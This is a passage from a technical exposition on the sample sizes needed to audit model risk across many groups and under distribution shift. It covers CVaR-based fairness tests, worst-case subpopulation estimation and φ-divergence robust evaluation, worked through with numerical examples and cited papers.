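The theorem applies only if every group's weight is at most a small constant times ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, that requires at least 10,000 groups even if the constant is 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with 1,024 groups. The scheme would have to find 80,000 pairs in 80,000 different groups.

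### How much cheaper is it?

With constants dropped, the bounds for 1,024 equal groups, ε = 0.1 and a = 0.25 are:

| Test | Bound | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, random draws | m/ε² | 102,400 |
| CVaR, random draws | √m/(aε²) + 1/(a²ε⁴) | 172,800 |
| CVaR, two people from each chosen group | 1/(a²ε⁴) | 160,000 |

Under these bounds, the CVaR test needs more data than the test it is meant to replace. With random draws, it needs less data only when there are more than about 1,800 groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also give a simpler but looser bound in terms of K, which multiplies the last term by the cube root of K. That raises the total to about 1.6 million tests and the threshold to roughly 64,000 groups.

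With random draws, however, the auditor can avoid the term 1/(a²ε⁴). It arises because an error of η in the average risk can change its square by almost 2η. If the auditor subtracts the estimated average from every loss before multiplying the pairs, the same error changes the result by only η². Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't make this change. With it, by a normal approximation, about 17,000 random draws would be enough for the CVaR test to keep both kinds of error near 5% in this example. Any test for the largest gap needs about 133,000, roughly eight times as many.

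The experiments in the paper use far fewer draws. They simulate 1,024 groups and a model whose rate is 5% in a randomly chosen fifth of them and 50% in the rest. When the groups are equally common, the gaps are 36 points in the badly treated fifth and nine points elsewhere. The variance is then 0.0324, 13 times the 0.0025 in the example above, so about 1,250 random draws should keep both kinds of error near 5%.

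Monteiro Paes and colleagues score each test by the area under its curve of false negatives against false positives. A perfect test has an area of 0, and guessing has an area of 0.5. They report areas below 0.2 for the CVaR tests with 300 draws, while a simple test for the largest gap stayed above 0.3 at every sample size they tried. But when the groups were equally common, they found that the CVaR test with random draws did about as well as the simple test at 512 draws.

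The paper's most striking result is an area close to 0 from only 100 tests, for equally common groups that the auditor can choose. Two people per group would make 50 pairs, which should give an area of about 0.25 by the normal approximation. The experiment may have used more people per group, but the paper doesn't give the number.

They also calculate that, with 50,000 random draws and ε = 0.1, an auditor could handle about 200,000 groups for the largest gap and 38 million for CVaR at a = 0.1. These figures come from the lower bounds alone, so the proofs don't rule out auditing that many groups, but known tests may not achieve it. The calculation also assumes that a test is reliable if its error probability is below 45%, which is only slightly better than the 50% from guessing.

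### What a passing result leaves out

A model can pass the CVaR test and still be wrong about almost everyone in one group. Suppose it errs on 5% of people in 1,023 groups and on 95% in the last. The largest gap is 90 points, but the CVaR at a = 0.25 is only 0.4 points, because the last group is averaged with 255 others. The variance is 0.0008, which is below the cutoff of 0.00125. One group out of 1,024 can't push the variance above the cutoff by itself, even with a gap of 100 points.

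The test can also raise an alarm over small gaps. If half the groups have a risk four points above the average and the other half four points below, the variance is 0.0016. An auditor with plenty of data would report a CVaR of at least ten points when the true CVaR is four. Real models rarely have exactly the same risk in every group, so an alarm is evidence of some difference but doesn't establish its size.

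Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the test may miss gaps in rare groups. They expect this to be uncommon in practice, leave testing this to later experiments, and recommend the smallest share a that the auditor's budget allows. But protecting every group requires setting a as low as 1/m, and their bound for the CVaR test is then worse than m/ε².

The same share gives much better protection when there are few groups. With four equally weighted groups, CVaR at a = 0.25 equals the worst group's value. *MESD* (2026) uses a CVaR-based score to compare how stable a model's explanations are across four groups defined by race and gender. In its recidivism data, one group had a stability of 0.73 under standard training, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for the others.

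Deciding how many groups an audit may overlook is partly a moral decision. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that verifying fairness for small groups raises both moral and statistical questions about method.

Other audits exclude small groups more directly. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so a group with 0.1% of the population can never score above 0.1 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) repeats Gohar and Cheng's objection that this weighting may fail to protect small groups even when the model treats them very unfairly. The experiments in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) were limited to finding failing subgroups that make up at least 5% of the population, about fifty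 times the size of one of 1,024 equal groups.

### Testing small groups one by one

Ferrara and colleagues test each group separately. They use a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian estimate with a neutral prior when any of the counts involved is below 30.

They also calculate the minimum group size needed to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, for the test to detect a disadvantage at the 5% level. In a smaller group, even the rejection of every member is too likely to happen by chance.

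An auditor who tests 1,024 fair groups at the 5% level should expect about 51 false alarms. Dividing the 5% among the groups, as in the union bound, raises the minimum group size from 35 members to 101. This minimum grows with the logarithm of m, the number of groups.

In a clinical audit of disagreement between two models, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that statistical power fell sharply as subgroups became narrower. Standard confidence intervals also contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies.

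Auditors can reduce the noise in small groups by *shrinkage*, which pulls each group's estimate toward the estimates for other groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that such methods often add some bias to reduce variance, and uses cross-validation to choose among them. The bias is most harmful when one group differs from all the others. In the example where one group has a 95% error rate, simple linear shrinkage based on ten tests per group would turn an observed rate of 95% for that group into an estimate of about 18%.

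### Using what the auditor knows about the model

Assumptions about the model can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs while still allowing an estimate of the largest gap between groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) compares the two groups that the model treats most differently, instead of comparing each group with the average. Estimating every group's rate directly still takes on the order of m/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's algorithm, ALeBi, needs fewer because the auditor knows which class of models the audited model belongs to, such as linear rules.

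Each query contains one person from every group, and the auditor receives only the differences between the model's outputs, which makes the model harder to copy during the audit. The number of queries is at most on the order of (D + log(4/δ))/ε, where D is a dimension that measures how rich the class of possible comparisons is. This bound grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

But each query runs the model once per group, so the number of model runs is m times the number of queries. If D were 10, auditing 1,024 groups with ALeBi at δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 would take 144 queries, ignoring constants. That is about 147,000 model runs, more than the 102,400 for direct estimation. At ε = 0.01, ALeBi would need about 1.5 million runs and direct estimation about 10 million.

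## The worst subpopulation of a given size

The audits in the previous section check only listed groups, so they miss any group that nobody thought to list. An evaluator can instead set a minimum size and estimate the model's risk in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share *a* of the test population, whoever belongs to it.

Formally, a distribution Q is in the family if the test population P is a mixture of Q and some remainder, with a weight of at least a on Q. Equivalently, no test case is more than 1/a times as likely under Q as under P. At a = 0.1, the family contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the patients.

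(The worked examples and short proofs are again calculations for this topic, not results from a paper, unless the text names a source.)

### Selecting patients by their loss

Suppose any criterion may define a subpopulation, including the loss itself. The worst subpopulation then consists of the patients with the highest losses, and the worst-case risk is the CVaR of the loss, for which the first section gave this formula:

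CVaR at share a = the minimum over θ of { θ + (1/a) · E[max(L − θ, 0)] }

To derive the formula, let w be the density ratio of any Q in the family, which lies between 0 and 1/a and averages 1 over P. For any number θ, the risk under Q is E[wL] = θ + E[w(L − θ)]. Replacing w with 1/a where L is above θ, and with 0 where L is below θ, cannot decrease the last term. The expression in braces is therefore an upper bound on the risk of every subpopulation in the family, for every θ. The bound is exact for the worst subpopulation when θ is the loss that separates the worst share a from the rest, so the smallest upper bound equals the largest risk. The formula is called the *dual* form, and it replaces a search over infinitely many subpopulations with a search over one number.

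As an example, suppose doctors grade a model's reports on 1,000 patients, from 0 for a correct report to 1 for a dangerous one.

| Loss | Patients | Of these, in the worst 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 40 |
| 0 | 800 | 0 |

The average loss is 6.8%. The worst 100 patients have a total loss of 20 + 20 + 8 = 48, so their average loss, the CVaR at a = 0.1, is 48%. The dual formula gives the same result at θ = 0.2. Sixty patients have losses above this threshold, by a total of 28, which is 0.028 when averaged over all 1,000 patients. The formula then gives 0.2 + 10 × 0.028 = 0.48.

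### The number of tests

Only about an of n tests fall in the worst share a, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as an average of an losses. That suggests a cost on the order of 1/(aε²). The published bounds confirm half of this. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) quotes two inequalities that Brown proved in 2007. For losses between 0 and 1, each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

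- the sample CVaR is at most √(5·ln(3/δ)/(an)) too low
- the sample CVaR is at most (1/a)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) too high

The number of tests needed grows only as 1/(aε²) for the limit on underestimates, but as 1/(a²ε²) for the limit on overestimates. With a = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and a 2.5% chance of failure allowed for each, the limit on underestimates needs 95,750 tests and the limit on overestimates needs 73,778. At a = 0.01, the limit on overestimates needs more tests than the limit on underestimates, about 7.4 million.

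The extra factor of 1/a is avoidable. Let θ be the true threshold. The sample CVaR is a minimum over all thresholds, so it is at most the value of the formula at θ, which is an ordinary average over the tests. The excess max(L − θ, 0) is positive for at most a fraction a of patients, so its variance is at most a. By Bernstein's inequality, 2(1 + ε/3)·ln(1/δ)/(aε²) tests are then enough to keep any overestimate within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

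A similar argument covers underestimates. If at most a·n of the tested patients belong to the true worst subpopulation, the sample CVaR is at least their total loss divided by a·n, which has the true CVaR as its mean and a variance of at most 1/(a·n). If more than a·n belong to it, the sample CVaR is at least their average loss, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. Together, the two arguments imply that about 30,000 tests are enough when a = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05.

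No method can improve on the order 1/(aε²). With 0/1 losses, the CVaR is the error rate divided by a, up to a maximum of 100%. At a = 0.1, a model that errs on 10% of patients has a CVaR of 100%, and one that errs on just under 9% has a CVaR of just under 90%. An estimate within five points is enough to distinguish the two models, and it takes about 4,600 tests by the sequential inequality. Estimating the average takes only 738 tests, but the number needed for the worst tenth does not depend on how many subpopulations there are.

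A model with a low CVaR needs fewer tests. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a limit on how far an estimate can fall below the true CVaR, and this limit uses the CVaR in place of the range of the losses. If the CVaR is 10%, about 5,600 tests are enough to rule out an underestimate of more than five points with 97.5% confidence.

With 1,000 graded reports, the CVaR estimate of 48% has a standard error of four points by a normal approximation, compared with 0.6 points for the average. Bounds that hold for every distribution of losses are much wider. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* also gives bounds that use the observed losses. For an upper limit with 95% confidence, the evaluator recalculates the CVaR as if the 3.9% of patients with the lowest losses had a loss of 1 instead, which gives 79%. Removing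 the 3.9% with the highest losses gives a lower limit of 26%.

### The worst case without the profile

The evaluator can thus estimate the worst-case risk over an infinite family, but not the risk profile. To see why, suppose the population has N equally likely patients, and a separate coin flip determines whether the model always or never errs on each one. The patients on whom it errs make up about half the population, so they are a subpopulation in the family, and the model's risk on them is 100%.

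An evaluator who knew the whole profile to within five points could pick a set of that size with an estimated risk of at least 95%, so the model would have to err on at least 90% of the patients in it. But the model errs on about half of the untested patients in any set, however the evaluator chose it. To reach 90%, the evaluator must have tested about 80% of the set, or 40% of the population, which is 400,000 tests for a million patients. If the population is continuous, no finite number of tests is enough. Estimating the CVaR at a = 0.1 takes about 30,000 tests in both cases.

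Wu and colleagues state that without additional structure on the family, the worst-case risk is no easier to estimate than the full profile. This family has such structure because it contains every subpopulation of the given size. The worst one therefore always consists of the patients with the highest losses, and the evaluator needs to know only how the losses are distributed, not which patients have them. In a family of 100 separate hospitals, by contrast, the evaluator has to find out which hospital the high losses come from.

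The hospitals that each treat half of the patient types are also subpopulations, each with a share of ½. The number of tests needed for the full profile includes a factor of log m, which can be proportional to the number of types, but estimating the CVaR at a = ½ takes on the order of 1/ε² tests for any number of types.

So a larger family is not always more expensive. Excluding some subpopulations can lower the worst-case risk and still make it harder to estimate.

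### When only attributes may define the subpopulation

The CVaR of the loss can be high even when the model serves no identifiable group badly. Suppose a model errs on a random 10% of patients, regardless of age, region or anything else. Its CVaR at a = 0.1 is 100%, because the patients it gets wrong make up a tenth of the population. But nobody could have identified those patients in advance, and the risk in every age group and every region is 10%.

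*Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) therefore lets the evaluator choose a set of attributes Z, such as age and region, and defines subpopulations only by these attributes. The *conditional risk*, μ(z), is the model's expected loss on patients with attributes z, and the worst-case risk is the CVaR of μ(Z). This worst-case risk is never higher than the CVaR of the loss, and adding attributes can raise it but never lower it.

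The evaluator observes losses but never the conditional risk μ. With only two age groups, the evaluator could estimate μ by averaging the losses in each group. With exact age, income and blood pressure, almost every patient has a different combination, and a single loss of 0 or 1 gives little information about the risk for that combination. The evaluator therefore has to estimate μ from patients with similar attributes.

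The 2021 paper does this in two stages. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in an extended version with the same title, add a correction. The full procedure is:

1. Divide the tested patients at random into K parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a regression that predicts a patient's loss from the attributes. Any machine learning method that minimizes squared error will do.
3. Predict the conditional risk of every patient in the part set aside, and apply the dual formula to these predictions.
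4. Find the patients in that part whose predicted risk is in the top share a. Add up their actual losses minus their predicted risks, divide by a times the number of patients in the part, and add the result to the estimate.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the K estimates.

The 2021 version uses two parts and omits step 4. Some patients must be set aside because a flexible regression can memorize the losses it was fitted to, and the method would then again select patients whose losses were high by chance.

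Splitting alone doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the true risk is 10% for everyone, but the predictions scatter around it with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The top tenth of predictions averages 15.3%, so the 2021 version gives a worst-case risk of 15.3% even though no group has a risk above 10%. In step 4, the same patients have an average loss of about 10%, so the correction of −5.3 points brings the estimate back to about 10%.

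When the cutoff for the top share is exact, the corrected estimate is the average actual loss in the predicted worst subpopulation. Any remaining bias comes from picking the wrong patients, which can only make the estimate too low. This bias is small if the regression is fairly accurate, because the patients it puts on the wrong side of the cutoff have risks close to the cutoff. Halving the regression error roughly halves both the number of misplaced patients and the amount by which each one lowers the estimate, so the bias falls to about a quarter.

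Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) propose a similar estimator in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. It also covers shifts in some variables while others stay fixed, such as a change in the mix of regions within each age group. They estimate the threshold θ separately instead of minimizing over it again. Li and colleagues argue that the paper's proof is wrong and that the estimator does not appear to be debiased. The practical difference may be small, because the dual formula is flat at its minimum, so a small error in θ hardly changes its value.

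### How fast the estimate converges

If the regression is accurate enough, estimating it does not add to the leading term of the error. Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate then has an error on the order of 1/√n and is approximately normal, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. If the patients in the worst tenth all have risks near 30%, an interval of plus or minus five points requires about 3,200 tests, by the normal approximation.

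The theorem requires the regression error to shrink faster than n^(−1/3) at every combination of attributes at once. It also requires the conditional risk to vary smoothly around the cutoff, with no large group of patients at exactly the same risk. The second condition excludes the model with a 10% risk for everyone, although the correction works in that example.

A second theorem holds for any n and shows how the cost depends on the regression. For a class of regression functions with VC dimension d, the error is at most on the order of

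(1/a) · √(d/n) + (2/a) · (the class's own approximation error)

up to logarithms. The first term requires on the order of d/(a²ε²) tests. For d = 10, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 400,000 without constants, compared with 4,000 for 1/(aε²). The second term doesn't shrink with more data. If the best function in the class misses the true conditional risk by one percentage point (root mean square), the bound allows an error of 20 points at a = 0.1.

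VC dimension is a poor guide for deep networks, which can predict well even when their VC dimension is enormous. Li and colleagues therefore give a third bound, which replaces VC dimension with the regression's measured error on the patients set aside. The sampling error in this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so the bound requires on the order of 1/(aε)⁴ tests, or 1.6 billion in the same example. The bound justifies using a large network for the regression, but it doesn't give a practical sample size.

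### Experiments with drug doses and satellite images

In a simulation where the true value was known, Li and colleagues made a classifier unreliable on the 5% of cases where one attribute was unusually high. They estimated its performance on the worst 30% of cases from samples of 1,000 to 256,000 cases, and the estimates approached the true value of 0.647.

They then studied models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. The data cover 4,788 patients, and any of the recorded features could be used to define a subpopulation. Earlier work had found that a linear model was as accurate on average as more complicated ones. Li and colleagues found that this also held in the worst subpopulations, down to 5% of patients, about the size of the smallest racial group among patients over 50. But in the worst 5%, every model's squared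 error was about six times its average.

Li and colleagues' largest experiment tested networks that classify satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They estimated worst-case risks from 11,483 images taken up to 2013, using attributes such as location, year and cloud cover, and compared the estimates with the networks' performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. One network, CLIP WiSE-FT, was first trained on captioned images from many sources, and the others were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes and can exceed 1.

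| Model | Loss, up to 2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 | 31% |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have chosen it. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest estimated worst-case risk, by a margin that grew as the share a shrank. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was the best of the four models, especially in Africa, where all of them did worst.

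The models' calibration may account for part of this. Li and colleagues adjusted the confidence of CLIP WiSE-FT's predictions until its average loss matched that of DenseNet ERM. Less confident predictions limit the loss from bad mistakes, which by itself lowers the worst-case estimate. CLIP WiSE-FT's loss barely rises in Africa even though its accuracy there is only 38%, compared with 61% on the earlier images. The adjustment cannot explain its lead in accuracy, but that lead is smaller than its lead in loss. The experiment also compares only four models on one dataset.

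### The smallest share with acceptable performance

An evaluator may find it easier to name an acceptable loss than to choose the share a. Li and colleagues define a *certificate of robustness* as the smallest share at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable. The worst-case risk never rises as the share increases, so the evaluator can find this value by repeatedly halving the range of possible shares.

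Suppose subpopulations of the 1,000 graded reports are selected by loss, and an average loss of up to 30% is acceptable. The total loss over all patients is 68, and 68/227 is just under 30%, so the estimated certificate is 22.7%. This means that every subpopulation with at least 22.7% of the patients has an acceptable average loss. The worst tenth has an average loss of 48%, which is above the limit.

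The 2021 paper also bounds the certificate's error. If the estimated worst-case risk at a share of 22.7% is within three points of the truth, and the error at other shares grows no faster than 1/a, then the true certificate is either below 20% or within a tenth of the estimate. A certificate below 20% would mean the model is more robust than estimated.

All these bounds weaken as a approaches zero. Li and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable. Their conjecture is true when the loss itself may define the subpopulation, because the lower bound is then on the order of 1/(aε²).

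### Many attributes and no smoothness

The regression works only if patients with similar attributes have similar risks. Without that assumption, the evaluator can't distinguish between the following two models. Model A errs on a random half of its attempts, whatever the patient's attributes. Model B either always errs or never errs on patients with a given combination of attributes, and which it does was chosen for each combination at random, with equal probability. In the worst tenth of patients, the risk is 50% for A and 100% for B.

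As long as no two tested patients have the same combination of attributes, the results look like fair coin flips for both models, so no method can guarantee an error below 25 points. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, the first repeated combination typically appears after about 1,200 random patients, and with thirty after about 39,000. The same birthday effect gave the factor √m for named groups. With continuous attributes, repeats never occur, so more tests don't help.

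Smoothness helps less as the number of attributes grows. By a classical result on nonparametric regression, if the conditional risk changes only gradually with each of ten attributes but may otherwise have any shape, the regression error shrinks as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many patients. By the same result, the n^(−1/3) condition of Li and colleagues can hold for every risk function with s derivatives only if s is larger than the number of attributes. The condition is realistic when the risk depends on few attributes or has a simple form that the regression can recover.

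An evaluator who can't justify such an assumption can still estimate a range for the worst-case risk. The CVaR of the loss is an upper limit. To estimate a lower limit, the evaluator can use the regression to pick out any subpopulation of share a, then average the loss on new patients in it. For model B, the range would be 50% to 100%.

Repeated tests can narrow the bracket when the noise comes from the model itself. A language model can answer the same prompt many times, so the evaluator can estimate the conditional risk of each sampled prompt without a regression. About log(n/δ)/ε² runs on each of n prompts bring every estimate within ε of the true risk, and on the order of 1/(aε²) prompts are enough for the CVaR. The total is on the order of 1/(aε⁴) runs, up to logarithmic factors, however many prompts the population contains. Repeated runs don't help when a patient's diagnosis is uncertain,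 because running the model again on the same X-ray leaves the diagnosis just as uncertain.

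## All distributions within a set distance of the test data

In the previous section, no patient could become more than 1/a times as likely as in the test population. An evaluator can instead limit the total change, allowing any mix of patients within a set distance of the tested one. *Distributionally robust evaluation* is the search for the largest expected loss over all these mixes.

(The worked examples and short derivations are again calculations for this topic unless the text names a source.)

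### Measuring the distance

Let P be the test population, Q a shifted population, and w the density ratio of Q to P. The *φ-divergence* of Q from P is the average of φ(w) over P, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The *divergence ball* of radius τ contains every Q whose φ-divergence from P is at most τ. The evaluator draws patients only from P.

| Divergence | φ(w) | Distance from 10% children to 50% | Worst-case risk in a ball of that radius |
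|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ · abs(w − 1) | 0.40 | 44% |
| KL | w·ln w − w + 1 | 0.51 | 35% |
| χ² | (w − 1)² | 1.78 | 30% |

The third column uses the two hospitals from the first section. The last column assumes a model that errs on 4% of patients at the hospital with few children. (CVaR fits the same scheme, with a φ that is zero up to w = 1/a and infinite beyond it.)

The evaluator can't search through every Q, but a dual formula again replaces the search, this time with one over two numbers:

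worst-case risk = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of { λτ + η + E[ λ · φ\*((L − η)/λ) ] }

Here φ\*(s) is the maximum over t ≥ 0 of { st − φ(t) }. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take the formula from earlier work by Shapiro. The risk under any Q in the ball can't exceed the formula's value, because that risk equals η + E[w(L − η)]. By the definition of φ\*, w(L − η) is at most λφ(w) + λφ\*((L − η)/λ), and the average of λφ(w) is at most λτ.

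For two of the divergences, one of the two numbers drops out:

- KL: the minimum over λ of { λτ + λ · ln E[exp(L/λ)] }
- χ²: the minimum over η of { η + √(1 + τ) · √E[max(L − η, 0)²] }

The evaluator estimates the worst-case risk by replacing the expectation with an average over the tested patients.

### When no number of tests is enough

In *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, Yan Li proves that the number of tests needed depends on how fast φ grows. If φ grows at most in proportion to w, as it does for total variation, no fixed number of tests is enough for every test population.

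Two outcomes are enough for the proof. Suppose a rare scanner fault spoils some X-rays, and the model errs on exactly those. The fault never occurs in population A and occurs with a tiny probability p in population B. The total variation ball has radius 0.2.

- Around A, the worst-case risk is 0, because a density ratio can't give weight to something that never happens.
- Around B, the worst-case risk is just over 20%, because an allowed shift can move a fifth of the weight onto the faulty X-rays.

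With probability (1 − p)ⁿ, a sample of n patients from B contains no faults and looks like a sample from A. The total variation distance between the two samples is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Le Cam's method* combines this distance with the first section's lower bound on error probabilities, ½(1 − TV). It shows that any estimate is off by at least ten points for at least one of A and B, with probability at least ½(1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that probability stays above 5% until n reaches 2.3 million. If p is one in a billion, the evaluator needs 2.3 billion tests to bring it down to 5%, and p can be even smaller.

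How fast φ grows determines how much of the radius a shift uses when it gives weight to a rare event. To give weight s to an event with probability p, a shift needs a density ratio of w = s/p there, which uses p·φ(w) = s·φ(w)/w of the radius. For total variation, φ(w)/w never exceeds ½ when w is above 1, so a shift can put the same weight on a one-in-a-billion event as on a one-in-a-thousand event while using almost the same amount of the radius. For KL and χ², the amount needed rises without limit as the event becomes rarer.

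The order of the arguments matters too. The function φ for KL(Q‖P) grows faster than linearly, but the one for KL(P‖Q), φ(w) = w − 1 − ln w, doesn't. Neither do those for χ²(P‖Q) and the Hellinger distance. Yan Li lists these three with total variation.

One repair is to let Q include cases that P never produces. Each unit of probability that Q puts on those cases adds to the distance the value that φ(w)/w approaches for very large w. Both populations then have a worst-case risk of about 20%, and the required number of tests no longer depends on P. But the evaluator has to know, or assume, that the model fails on some possible input. For 0/1 losses under total variation, the worst-case risk is then the average plus τ, up to a maximum of 100%. The evaluator can estimate the average with the usual 738 tests, but the added τ comes from the assumption.

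### Why faster growth makes the problem finite

If φ grows faster than linearly, some number of tests works for every population. The proof uses *truncation*:

1. Cap the density ratio at a large number W. In any allowed shift, each unit of weight on patients above the cap costs at least φ(W)/W, so their total weight is at most τ divided by φ(W)/W. With W large enough, ignoring the excess changes the risk by only a small fraction of ε.
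2. Keep λ above ε/(8τ) in the dual formula. This raises the minimum by at most ε/8.
3. In the remaining range, the expression in the dual formula is at most a multiple of W and changes gradually with λ and η. Cover the range with a finite grid, apply Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point, and combine the results with a union bound.

None of these steps uses anything about P. They give a number of tests on the order of W²/ε², up to logarithms, and for the common divergences a sharper analysis brings the number down to the order of the lower bound. For losses between 0 and 1, that lower bound is

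1/ε² + W(τ/ε)/ε

where W(y) is the density ratio at which φ(W)/W reaches y. The first term is the familiar cost of an average, and the second is the cost of finding rare events that an allowed shift could make common.

### KL and χ² compared

For KL, φ(W)/W is roughly ln W − 1, so W(y) grows exponentially and the second term quickly becomes very large. Yan Li's lower bound again comes from comparing a population without the rare event to one with it. The event must be rare enough for the sample to miss, but common enough that an allowed shift can give it a weight of 0.05.

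At a KL radius of 0.5, the event can have a probability of about one in 8,000, and the evaluator needs about 4,000 tests. At a radius of 1, its probability can be less than one in a million, and the evaluator needs about 600,000 tests. With fewer tests, any estimate can have at least a one-in-four chance of being off by 2.5 points or more.

In the same example with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8,800 tests at radius 0.5 and 1.3 million at radius 1. Halving the allowed error ε at radius 0.5 raises the bound to 2.7 million tests, whereas it only quadruples the number needed to estimate an average.

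For χ², the lower bound on the number of samples is on the order of (1 + τ)/ε², so it grows only linearly with the radius τ. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.1 requires a χ² radius of about 10,000, but a KL radius of only 1.06. In the two-population example, a χ² ball of radius 100 requires only about 23,000 tests.

A radius of 1 means different things for different divergences, so it is fairer to compare balls that are just large enough to contain every subpopulation with at least a tenth of the patients. Concentrating all the weight on a share a of the population takes a KL radius of ln(1/a), a χ² radius of 1/a − 1 or a total variation radius of 1 − a. At ε = δ = 0.05, this gives:

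| Family | Radius | Tests that every method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 (CVaR) | – | 4,600 |
| χ² ball | 9 | 2,100 |
| KL ball | 2.30 | 590 billion |
| Total variation ball | 0.9 | no number is enough |

The χ² bound is realistic for 0/1 losses, where a model with average risk r has a worst-case risk of r + √(τ·r(1 − r)), capped at 100%. Under a normal approximation, estimating this worst-case risk takes at most 1 + τ times as many tests as estimating the average, or about 3,800 tests at radius τ = 9.

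### Between KL and χ²

KL and χ² belong to the *Cressie–Read family*, in which φ grows as the power k of w:

φ(w) = ( wᵏ − kw + k − 1 ) / ( k(k − 1) )

At k = 2 this function is half the χ² function, and it approaches the KL function as k approaches 1. With a smaller k, it penalizes extreme reweighting less. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error in estimating the worst-case risk shrinks as n to the power −1/max(k\*, 2), up to a logarithmic factor, where k\* = k/(k − 1). They also prove that no method has a faster rate over all test populations.

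| k | k\* | Order of the number of tests | Factor when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/ε² | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1/ε³ | 8 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 1/ε⁵ | 32 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1/ε¹¹ | 2,048 |

For k above 2, the order stays at 1/ε².

The exponent comes from the dual formula, which for this family raises max(L − η, 0) to the power k\*, averages the result, and takes the k\*-th root. An event with probability p on which the model always fails can therefore raise the worst-case risk by about p^(1/k\*). A sample of n tests misses an event of probability 1/n more than a third of the time, so the estimate can easily be too low by about n^(−1/k\*). At k = 2 this error is no worse than the ordinary error of an average, but for smaller k it is the larger of the two.

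The constants in the upper bound are loose. For a χ² ball of radius 1, the theorem requires 87 million tests at ε = δ = 0.05, while the normal approximation for 0/1 losses gives about 770. The slow rates also describe the hardest population for each n. For a fixed population, Duchi and Namkoong show that, under regularity conditions, the parameters of a model trained to minimize the worst-case risk converge at the usual 1/√n rate.

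### Choosing the radius

The radius determines both the worst-case risk and how many samples are needed to estimate it, but we can't tell from the test data how far the next hospital's distribution will be from this one's. Duchi and Namkoong call how to choose φ and the radius an important open question.

They suggest two rules of thumb for choosing the radius when training a model. The first splits the data into five groups by the value to be predicted, sets aside a fifth of each group, and picks the radius whose trained model does best on its worst held-out set. The second uses a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. Both worked well in their simulations, though average performance fell moderately, and neither guarantees protection against shifts larger than the chosen radius.

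They also trained classifiers to recognize 120 dog breeds and counted a classification as correct if the right breed was among the top five guesses. For the hardest breed, accuracy rose from 3% with ordinary training to 17% with robust training. Average accuracy over all breeds also rose, from 28% to 38%, so part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting rather than protection against shifts.

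Some statisticians use the same formula with a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This gives a confidence interval for the average risk under P, but the interval is not guaranteed to hold if the population changes.

An evaluator can also measure earlier shifts and use the largest one as the radius. For the two hospitals with different shares of children, this gives a KL radius of 0.51. But KL divergence adds up over independent features, so ten features that each change this much give a radius of 5.1. A ball that large contains every subpopulation with at least 0.6% of the patients. Any model that errs on more than 0.6% of patients therefore has a worst-case risk of 100%.

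### Implausible shifts

A ball that contains the real shift also contains many others, and the worst of them may be unlike anything that happens in practice. If the hospitals differ only in their share of children, a model with a 4% risk at the first has a risk of at most 20% at the second, even if all its errors are on children. The worst-case risk over the smallest KL ball that contains the second hospital's distribution is 35%.

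The excess arises because the worst shift reweights patients according to the model's loss. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, prove for a wide class of such balls that the worst shift's density ratio never decreases as the risk increases. In the example, the worst shift makes each patient about nine times as likely if the model gets that patient wrong, regardless of the patient's other characteristics.

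With 0/1 losses, the average risk determines the whole distribution of losses, so the worst-case risk over any divergence ball ranks models by their average error rate. To distinguish a model that fails on one region from a model with equally many scattered errors, the evaluator needs to use graded losses or apply the ball to the conditional risk, as in the previous section.

### Trusting only the ranking

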